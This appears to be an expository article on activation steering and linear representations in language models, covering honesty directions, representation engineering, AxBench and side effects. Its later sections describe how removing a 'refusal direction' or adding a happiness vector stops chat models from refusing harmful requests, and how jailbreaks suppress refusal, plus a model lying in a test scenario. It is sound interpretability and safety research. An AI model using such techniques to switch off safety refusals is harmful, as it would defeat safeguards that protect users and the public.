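# Linear directions for honesty, harmlessness and other concepts: steering language models and explaining change across their layers

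## Activations, directions and two kinds of change across layers

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. For many concepts, including honesty, researchers have found that these numbers differ between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, often in much the same direction from one text to the next. Adding a vector in that direction can make the model behave as if the property were present. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe the practice as first finding out how the model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to control the output. It is harder to tell whether such a direction can also explain how a whole network changes, either from layer to layer while it processes a text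 or when its developers train it further.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A tokenizer replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might become 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and the model adds information about the token's position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a final step converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

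An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta that researchers have often used for this work, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Because the number of layers varies between models, authors often give a layer's position as a percentage, called its depth. For example, layer 16 of 32 is at 50% depth.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens of the text, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the activation. Each computes an output and adds it to what was there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

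h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP. h_ℓ is therefore the initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the practice of treating it as a channel that all layers share goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). (The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before attention or the MLP processes it.) The addition matters for steering because a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the sum at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it.

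### Base models, fine-tuning and LoRA

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which for Llama 2 was two trillion tokens. It continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example dialogues and then reward the answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of texts.

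Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, that is, every number in the matrices that the layers multiply activations by. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the cheap alternative. It leaves a chosen weight matrix W as it was and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the correction needs 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The number of columns in B, here eight, is the rank.

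At rank one, LoRA comes close to steering. B is then a single column b and A a single row a, and for an incoming activation h the corrected matrix gives

W′h = Wh + (a·h) b

The correction always adds a multiple of the same vector b, and only the size of the multiple depends on the text. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, the correction amounts to a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) does the reverse. It builds a rank-one weight change from a steering vector and proves that, for the average activation, the change outputs a non-negative multiple of that vector. The similarity between corrections and steering vectors is limited, because a rank-eight correction can write in eight directions, developers usually apply LoRA to many layers at once, and a correction inside attention may change which tokens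 the model draws on, an effect that no fixed vector describes.

### Directions, with an example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096. Somebody runs a model on honest and on dishonest texts and averages the activations at one layer. The honest average is (3, 1, 2) and the dishonest average is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting gives the difference-in-means vector:

v = mean(honest) − mean(dishonest) = (2, 0, 2)

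With a real model, the texts need to be chosen carefully. Braun used 250 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour and ran each question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other, recording the activation of the answer token at layer 13. Because the two texts in each pair are so similar, most of what they have in common cancels. Anything that regularly accompanies the property does not cancel, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that it can contaminate the vector. If the honest texts in the example were also more formal, part of (2, 0, 2) would represent formality.

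The length of v is the square root of 2² + 0² + 2², about 2.83. Dividing v by its length leaves a vector of length one, and this is what "direction" means from here on:

u = v / ‖v‖ ≈ (0.71, 0, 0.71)

The projection of an activation h on u measures how far h extends in the direction of u. It is the dot product h·u, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For h = (2, 5, 4) the projection is about 4.24. The 5, although it is h's largest entry, doesn't affect this result because the middle entry of u is 0. The honest average has a projection of 3.54 and the dishonest average has one of 0.71, so this activation lies further towards honesty than the average for honest text.

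Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity of (2, 5, 4) and (2, 0, 2) is about 0.63.

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation, and the multiplier α is the steering strength:

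h′ = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the activation (2, 5, 4) becomes (3, 5, 5). Removing the direction, which researchers also call ablation, takes away exactly as much of u as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h·u) u

This turns (2, 5, 4) into (−1, 5, 1), whose projection on u is zero. It also maps the honest and dishonest averages to the same point, (0.5, 1, −0.5), removing the difference that defined the vector.

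Removing a direction differs from subtracting the vector. Subtracting all of v from (2, 5, 4) gives (0, 5, 2), which still points somewhat towards honesty, and the same subtraction would overshoot for some other activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the related point that the effect of adding a difference-in-means vector depends on its length, while the effect of removal depends only on its direction. If v had been (4, 0, 4), adding half of it would have moved the activation twice as far, but removal would still have given (−1, 5, 1). Success with both operations is therefore evidence for two slightly different claims, although papers tend to report it as evidence for one.

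### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis would explain why subtracting two averages can yield a vector worth adding to a model. Under this hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts as directions, adding directions combines the concepts, and the length along a direction expresses intensity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation in which several features are present as a weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x its strength. Only this last step has to be linear, and the computation by which the model works out from the text that somebody is lying can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also shows, in very small networks, that a model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are almost at right angles and it tolerates some interference,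 which is called superposition. Moving an activation along one of these directions therefore also slightly affects the features whose directions overlap with it.

The idea is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a small recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model that processes words one at a time. To complete "a is to b as c is to …", they computed b − a + c and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. King − Man + Woman gave a vector very close to that of Queen. The method was less reliable than this example suggests, since the best vectors got only 39.6% right on 8,000 questions about grammar (good is to better as rough is to …), though guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy also depends on the test. In *A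 Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

Elhage and colleagues popularized the hypothesis for modern networks. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, formalized the hypothesis using pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues summarize the formal statement in three parts: the differences between all such pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe (a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict the concept) can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The mathematics connecting these parts covers only the last layer, but experiments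 mostly find the clearest and most steerable directions in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a model uses. It has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts. Lee and colleagues fairly object that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that turns out not to be linear can be treated as one the hypothesis doesn't cover. They ask researchers who claim linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and set of texts.

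They also distinguish between a concept being present in an activation and the model using it. Projecting an activation onto a reading vector shows whether the concept is present, while adding a writing vector to an activation makes the model express the concept. The two vectors can coincide but need not, and Yao and colleagues give a reason to keep them apart. Suppose somebody records the first number of every activation in units half as large, so that it doubles. The first entry of a difference-in-means vector then doubles too, but the first entry of a probe must halve for the probe to give the same score as before. The two are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of 4,096 numbers.

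### Drift and shift

People say that a network "reorganises across its depth" in two senses, and the evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

Drift is the change in a concept's direction from one layer to the next within a single model. It needs no training, only one pass through the network. Because layers add to the residual stream, there is an exact expression for it. Write v_ℓ for the difference-in-means vector at layer ℓ, and d for the difference between what the next layer writes, on average, for honest texts and for dishonest ones. Then

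v_(ℓ+1) = v_ℓ + d

If the next layer adds nothing that depends on honesty, the vector stays the same. If, in the three-number example, the layer adds (0, 2, −2) more for honest texts, the vector changes from (2, 0, 2) to (2, 2, 0). These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the direction has turned by 60 degrees in one layer.

A shift is the difference between two activations at the same layer for the same text, taken from two versions of a model:

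s_ℓ = h_ℓ(after) − h_ℓ(before)

"Before" and "after" can refer to training, or to a run without steering and a run with it. Finding shifts at many layers does not show that anything was altered at many layers. Let F(h) stand for everything the next layer adds when it receives h. If somebody adds αv at one layer and leaves the rest of the network alone, the shift one layer later is

αv + [F(h + αv) − F(h)]

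This is the original push plus the next layer's response to it, and the layer after that responds to both. A single intervention can therefore affect activations all the way to the output.

Yao and colleagues caution that a vector can't be moved from one place in a network to another just because vectors in both places have the same length, and that the move needs an explicit map. The problem is milder in the residual stream, because every layer adds to the same sum. Braun cites one group that found directions can keep their meaning across layers, and another that found a vector loses much of its effect far from the layer it came from. Both findings would be explained if directions changed gradually from layer to layer.

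Drift also affects how much a single vector can explain. Three claims about this are easy to confuse, though they differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that one vector at one layer is enough to produce a behaviour, which leaves open what else training changed. A stronger claim is that each layer has its own vector and the shifts at that layer lie along it. This is trivially true for a single text, since any shift lies along itself, so the claim is only informative when the shifts for many different texts line up. In Llama 2 7B, such an account takes 32 vectors, or 131,072 numbers. The strongest claim is that one vector of 4,096 numbers describes the shifts at every layer, which requires the direction to hardly drift at all. If training moved activations along (1, 0, 1) at one layer and by an equal distance along (1, 0, −1) at the next, one vector per layer would describe the change perfectly,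 but no shared direction could capture more than half of it, measured by squared length.

### Four tests

A direction passes the sufficiency test if adding it produces the behaviour in a model that did not show it. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly, as the behaviour occurring when only the component in question is active. Steering leaves the rest of the network running, so a pass means that the direction is enough given everything else the model does. It does not establish that the vector is the model's own representation of the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla found that steering vectors for 950 concepts matched the corresponding learned features inside a small Gemma model no more often than chance.

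To test whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, researchers remove the direction and check whether the behaviour stops. If it continues, the model may have another way to produce it. The behaviour can also stop because the removal badly damaged the model, so a careful experiment checks that other abilities survive.

The share of the shift is the fraction of its squared length that lies along the direction:

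share = (s·u)² / ‖s‖²

This is the square of the cosine similarity between the two. Squared lengths are the right measure because, by Pythagoras, the shares along a full set of perpendicular directions sum to one. For many texts, one sums the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing.

These measures can disagree. Suppose that the later layers of the three-number model respond only to the sum of the first and third numbers, and that the model admits a mistake whenever this sum exceeds 7. For (2, 5, 4) the sum is 6, so the model does not admit the mistake. Training then shifts the activation by (1, 2, 1) to (3, 7, 5), which raises the sum to 8, and the model admits it. Steering the original model with half of v gives (3, 5, 5), where the sum is also 8, so the model again admits the mistake. Removing the direction (1, 0, 1) from the trained model's activation reduces the sum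 to 0, and the admission disappears. The direction therefore passes the tests of sufficiency and necessity. Yet the squared length of the shift is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the part along (1, 0, 1) accounts for only 2 of that, or one third. The other two thirds lie along (0, 1, 0), so ranking directions by share would put (0, 1, 0) first, even though adding or removing it has no effect on whether the model admits the mistake.

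Comparing a direction with random ones shows how much of its apparent effect could be due to chance. On average, a random direction captures 1/d of any shift, where d is the number of dimensions. The example has three dimensions, so its share of one third is exactly the chance average. In 4,096 dimensions that average falls to 0.024%, and a share of one third would be more than a thousand times higher. Random vectors can also change behaviour, and a quarter of those as long as (1, 0, 1) would push the sum past 7. For steering, the random vector must have the same length as the real one, since a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's output.

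A uniformly random direction is an easy baseline to beat, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Shuffling the labels "honest" and "dishonest" before taking the averages gives a harder baseline. The common finding that two concepts' vectors are nearly at right angles is also less informative in high dimensions. Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors are nearly at right angles too, with a cosine similarity typically around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

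## Honesty in Llama 2: finding a direction and steering with it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction they could use both to tell whether a language model is being honest, from the projection onto it, and to make the model more honest, by adding it. Other researchers had already used directions for each purpose. This paper treated reading and control as parts of one method, tried the method on more than ten concepts, and called the field representation engineering. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 Chat or Vicuna, a family of chat models built on Llama. These models are long out of date, so the scores below are of historical interest, but later work still uses the methods.

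### The three-step scan

The procedure for finding a direction is called linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. Zou and colleagues gave the model each of a set of true statements twice, as if the model had written it. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the statement was identical both times, any difference in the model's activations on it had to come from the instruction.

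Next they recorded the activations at every layer for each token of the statement, reasoning that a model has to apply the instruction each time it produces a token. To find a concept such as truthfulness, rather than a way of behaving, they used a different prompt, which asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer and stops just before the model would state the amount. For this prompt, they recorded the activations only at the last token.

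The last step turns the recordings into one direction per layer. Zou and colleagues subtracted the "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one, scaled each difference to length one, and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most, which is the first principal component. Applied directly to these differences, PCA would remove the honesty direction along with the average. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 1, 2), (2, 1, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, −1, 2). Their average is (2, 0, 2), the honesty direction from the earlier example. Subtracting it leaves only (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the first principal component is (0, 1, 0), which has nothing to do with honesty. Zou and colleagues therefore flipped the sign of every other difference. The average is then zero, and the first principal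 component is (0.71, 0, 0.71), the honesty direction scaled to length one.

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to use labels to decide which direction is "honest". The paper calls the method unsupervised, but this is true only of finding the direction. Choosing its sign and the layer is supervised. With well-matched pairs, the result should be close to the difference-in-means vector. The two differ when something other than the concept varies more from pair to pair. Between 5 and 128 pairs were typically enough, but Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs on few examples did much worse because the examples happened to share a superficial feature, which PCA picked up.

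### Reading: lie detection and TruthfulQA

The honesty vectors distinguished held-out examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. This was a modest test, since the held-out prompts had the same form as those that produced the vectors. Zou and colleagues therefore asked Vicuna-33B-Uncensored what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, and what it would tell the police after killing someone. The model admitted the copying but claimed to have killed in self-defence. A scan of the first 40 tokens of each answer showed visibly more dishonesty in the second.

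They then built a lie detector that adds up the negated honesty projections from the 20 middle layers for each token. It also responded when the model only considered the consequences of lying. In one scenario the model truthfully said it would report a D− to its teacher, but at that point C had a probability of 37.3%, against 39.8% for D. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was close to lying, though a sceptic could call the detector's response a false alarm. The paper gives examples but no systematic evaluation, so it reports no rate of missed lies or false alarms.

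The detector is meant to detect honesty, which is different from truthfulness. A truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest model asserts what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. For example, a model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but not truthful, and better training data might correct the error. If the model has learned the right date but gives a different one, it is dishonest, and more knowledge would not help.

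Zou and colleagues argue that Llama 2 had a problem with honesty. Their evidence comes from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with one correct answer. The standard score is how often the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. They compared this score with the results of two other methods, asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words and choosing the answer with the highest projection on a truthfulness vector. The ranges cover three sets of source texts.

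| Llama 2 Chat | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The activations clearly contained information about the right answer that the standard score did not reflect. It is less clear that this amounts to dishonesty. The model may assign a high probability to a common misconception simply because people often write it, and calling that a lie assumes that the projection represents the model's belief. In the 13B model, asking outright worked about as well as the scan, so most of the gap there was between two ways of questioning the same model.

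### Control: one fixed vector or a new one for each input

The simplest way to control the model is to add the honesty reading vector to its activations. In demonstrations, this made a model tell the truth about the world's highest mountain after it had been prompted to lie, and subtracting the vector made it lie when it would otherwise have told the truth. The drawback is that a fixed vector changes the activations in the same way for every input.

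A contrast vector is specific to the input. While answering a question, the model also processes it with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer". The difference between the activations from these two runs becomes the steering vector. Zou and colleagues added a quarter of this vector at every third layer, starting from layer 8 in the 7B model and layer 10 in the 13B model. They steered the earlier layers first and recomputed the vector for each later one, because changing the activations at one layer changes the input to the layers after it. The procedure needs more than three times the usual computation.

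To avoid that cost, they trained the effect into the weights with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). Ordinary fine-tuning rewards particular words. LoRRA instead trains a LoRA correction so that the activations of the adapted model approach a target:

target = h + αv_c + βv_r

Here h is the original model's activation, v_c is the contrast vector and v_r is the reading vector. For honesty they set α to 5 and β to 0, so the reading vector had no effect. In effect, they chose the shift in advance and trained the model to produce it, using rank-eight corrections to some of the attention matrices. Training took only 40 to 80 steps.

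| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9% to 54.0%, came from the contrast vectors, which change with every question and every layer. The fixed vectors gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. The best result therefore did not use a fixed direction, although the paper is often read as showing that honesty is a direction one can turn up.

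Of the four tests, the honesty experiments mainly address sufficiency, but Zou and colleagues did remove directions for another concept, utility, or how pleasant a situation is. They compared five ways of finding the utility vector in the 13B model. Logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, gave the most accurate vector for reading utility, but steering with it hardly changed the output. The difference between the activations for "love" and "hate" worked well for both reading and steering, but removing it had no noticeable effect. Difference in means worked best across reading, steering and removal. In an experiment on memorised quotations, they also used random vectors as a control. Llama 2 13B completed 89.3% of famous quotations word for word. It still completed at least 85.4% when they added shuffled vectors, but only 37.9% when they subtracted the better of two memorisation vectors.

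### Harmful requests

A separate experiment asked whether jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, work by making harmful requests look harmless to the model. Zou and colleagues scanned Vicuna-13B on 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions. The resulting vectors told new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, and still did so when the instructions carried a jailbreak. The information was therefore present while the model complied. (Refusal has a direction of its own, which the next section examines.)

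Adding a harmfulness vector to everything would make a model suspicious of everything, so they also tried a conditional rule:

h′ = h + sign(h·v) v

This conditional rule adds v to activations that already point towards harmfulness and subtracts it from those that point away. When a nonsensical suffix was added to harmful requests as a jailbreak, Vicuna refused 16% of them without steering, 81% with the constant vector and 83% with the conditional rule. Without any jailbreak, the unmodified model refused 99% of harmful requests and followed 94% of benign ones. Steering left the refusal rate for harmful requests at 99%, but the model followed fewer benign requests, 86% with the constant vector and 88% with the conditional rule.

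### Two other methods from 2023

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, were more selective about where to push. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. For every head in LLaMA-7B, the first Llama, Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many heads did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3%. They chose the 48 best heads and shifted their outputs:

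x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the head's output, θ is its truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α is the strength, set to 15 in the main experiments. Heads whose outputs vary more along that direction are therefore shifted further. The shift doesn't depend on the input, so each layer needs only one constant vector, which can be stored in the model's weights.

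On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score, labelled "truthfulness" in the abstract, is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so that a model cannot score well by always replying "I have no comment". The share of true answers alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. These scores are for answers that the model wrote freely and are not comparable with Zou's. On LLaMA-7B, when each method could use only 5% of the questions, the intervention raised the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%.

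Li and colleagues also tested random directions, a comparison missing from Zou's honesty results. At the best strength for each, a random direction scored 31.2%, the probe's direction 34.8% and the difference in means 42.3%. The effect therefore depended on the direction, and the vector trained to separate true from false was again not the best one to add. A second probe, restricted to directions at right angles to the first, still did better than chance, so even within one head, information about truth was not confined to a single direction.

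Contrastive activation addition simplified the whole procedure. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built difference-in-means vectors from paired answers to multiple-choice questions, as Braun later did. They then added each vector at a single layer to every token after the user's prompt. Later papers often cite the work under Panickssery's former name, Rimsky.

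They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In the 13B model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The paper's figures contain exceptions to its claim that the method works for all seven behaviours. For example, adding the sycophancy vector to the 13B model slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. The vector alone did better than a system prompt asking for the behaviour in four cases and worse in three. Using both usually worked best. Steering did little harm to general knowledge. The average probability of the correct answers on a standard test was 0.63 without steering and stayed between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

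### How the results vary with depth

Zou's scans gave the strongest readings of honesty in the middle layers. The best place to read also depended on the token. For utility, the word "happiness" in the prompt was most informative in the middle layers, while the last token remained informative in the later ones. Plots of the activations for six emotions showed separate clusters forming gradually from layer to layer. (The paper also compared truthfulness in base and chat models, a question for a later section.)

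These scans can't measure how the honesty direction drifts across layers, because each layer has its own reading vector. A run of high scores shows only that honesty is readable at each of those layers. Panickssery and colleagues compared vectors across layers and found that neighbouring layers had similar vectors and distant layers less similar ones, with similarity falling more slowly in the second half of the network. In the 7B model, the activations for the two answers to the refusal questions separated suddenly at layer 10 of 32. Steering worked best around layer 13, about 40% of the way through the network.

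Panickssery and colleagues also added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It worked there too, at some earlier layers even better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The drop is curious because the direction was changing more slowly in the later layers. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information, so changing it has little effect. Part of the reason may be that activations grow longer with depth, which makes a vector of fixed length relatively smaller, though that should produce a gradual decline. If they are right, a concept can still be readable in a late layer when it is too late to steer with it.

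### Representations or circuits

Zou and colleagues also argue that the right unit for explaining neural networks is the representation, a pattern of activity across a whole population of neurons. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to reverse-engineer a network by finding circuits, which are sets of neurons or features whose connections carry out a task.

They object to relying on circuits partly because finding one takes a great deal of manual work. They also think circuits are insufficient in principle. Some image-recognition networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, and language models show similar resilience. If a function survives the loss of the parts that supposedly carry it out, they argue, a circuit cannot be the full explanation. They also argue that the level of description matters, since people rarely understand a program best by reading its machine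 code, even though the program is nothing more than that code. They recommend working from both ends rather than abandoning circuit research.

A mechanistic researcher could fairly reply that resilience refutes only the idea of a circuit without backups, since a description of the circuit can include components that take over when others fail. More importantly, a direction identifies a quantity without explaining how the network computes it. Directions may well describe how a network changes with depth, but explaining why a direction turns requires studying the components that turn it. In the formula for drift, v_(ℓ+1) = v_ℓ + d, a scan measures v at each layer, but d is the combined output of particular attention heads and an MLP. Location also matters, as Li and colleagues scored 42.3% when they shifted selected heads and 35.4% when they shifted all of them.

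### Good detectors, poor steering vectors

By 2025 there were many ways to find a direction but no common test of them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It covered 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in each model, with 144 example texts per concept. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into many directions, with only a few of them active at once. These autoencoders come from the mechanistic tradition, so the benchmark also compared methods from the two schools.

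AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it; guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the steered model must follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. A language model judge gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

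| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means was the best detector but steered much less well than a prompt or fine-tuning. The linear probe had an even larger gap between detection and steering, as Zou's utility experiment and Li's comparison of directions had suggested. A probe only has to separate two groups of texts, and it may do so best by relying on numbers in the activation that later layers barely use. Prompting also scored higher on the larger model, at about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B, while the score for difference in means hardly changed.

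Like difference in means, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, steers by adding one vector, but it trains that vector to detect the concept and to make the desired text more probable. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, against 0.637 for LoRA. Much of the weakness of difference in means therefore came from how it chooses the vector, not from the limits of a single direction.

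Two of the low scores on AxBench need qualifying. AxBench computed LAT from randomly paired activations, without the specially designed prompts that Zou and colleagues considered essential. They had shown that accuracy for utility falls a good deal without those prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's AxBench score with sparse autoencoders when they used labelled data to select and name the features. The choice of concepts also matters, because prompting may be unusually good at working the Golden Gate Bridge into an unrelated answer, which is a different task from being honest.

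### Which texts give good vectors

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that texts displaying the desired behaviour are a poor source for steering vectors, although researchers often use them. They varied only the source of the activations, not the steering method, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets included mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing and talking nonsense. An attempt counted as successful if the answer showed the target and remained readable.

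Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, with no answer attached, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time, and those averaged over prompt and answer together succeeded 42.6% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's state just before it produces the behaviour is much more useful than its states across an answer that displays it.

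To test this, they used tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which are complete once the answer appears. Activations from before the answer again steered far better than activations from texts that included it. When they also took the vectors from prompt and answer together and removed the component along the "about to do it" direction, success in Gemma fell from 52.1% to 30.5%.

The finding partly clarifies how the older methods work. In Zou's honesty scan, the model is given only true statements, even when it is instructed to be dishonest, so the vector must come from the instruction and what it prepares the model to do. Contrastive activation addition takes its vector from activations at the answer letter, after the choice has been written, and the finding suggests this is a less promising position.

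Ye and colleagues also propose an improvement called tail subtraction. They take the activation for a prompt that sets up the behaviour and subtract the activation for the same final question and unfinished answer without the set-up. This should remove the topic of the question and leave the preparation for the behaviour. With averaged vectors in Gemma, the success rate was 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary contrast with negative examples. These are the best results over many layers and strengths, so a user who must choose one setting beforehand should expect a lower rate.

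### Side effects

The 2023 paper already reported a side effect of steering that a user couldn't have predicted from the vector's name. Llama 2 Chat 13B complied with none of 500 harmful instructions, but after Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness, it complied with all of them.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects systematically in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five methods to steer the models to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and then tested them on 18 datasets that also cover sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on everything except the target, so gains and losses don't cancel out. For example, changes of +0.1, −0.1 and 0 on three datasets give an entanglement of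 about 0.08.

The two methods that remove a difference-in-means direction were the most effective against refusal and bias. This result doesn't reflect the vectors alone, because contrastive activation addition also starts from a difference in means but adds it at one layer, whereas the strongest method removes its direction throughout the network. Every method had substantial side effects, even though Siu and colleagues discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary text too much. Scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal reduced performance on commonsense morality by up to 26%.

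Given superposition, we would expect some interference of this kind. Siu and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism, and their results suggest that the effects are hard to predict from a concept's name. For example, steering against hallucination moved one model's political views 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left.

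## Refusal of harmful requests: the direction and its path through later layers

The 2023 experiments on honesty mostly tested whether adding a direction is enough to change behaviour, but researchers studying refusal have also tested removing one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means vector from harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that harmful requests lead to refusal through this direction.

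Researchers usually add a refusal vector at one layer but remove its direction at every layer. If removal stops a model from refusing, that doesn't show that the direction stays the same across layers. The model might rely on it at only a few layers, in which case removing it there would be enough and removing it elsewhere might make no difference.

Removing the direction did little damage to general abilities, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the removal in seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points. So the direction also affects how a model handles misconceptions, which have no obvious connection with harmful requests.

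"Refusal direction" may also be too specific a name, because the difference in means reflects both that the instructions are harmful and that the model is about to refuse them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues that separated the two. They took a harmfulness direction from a token of the instruction and a refusal direction from a token after the instruction. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This agrees with Zou's finding that harmfulness was readable in Vicuna's activations even while the model complied.

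### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. They used gradient descent to find directions, rather than averaging activations. Starting from a random vector, they adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal more likely, and removing its direction stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. Removing the directions they found worked about as well as removing the difference in means, and the drop in the models' TruthfulQA scores was on average 40% smaller.

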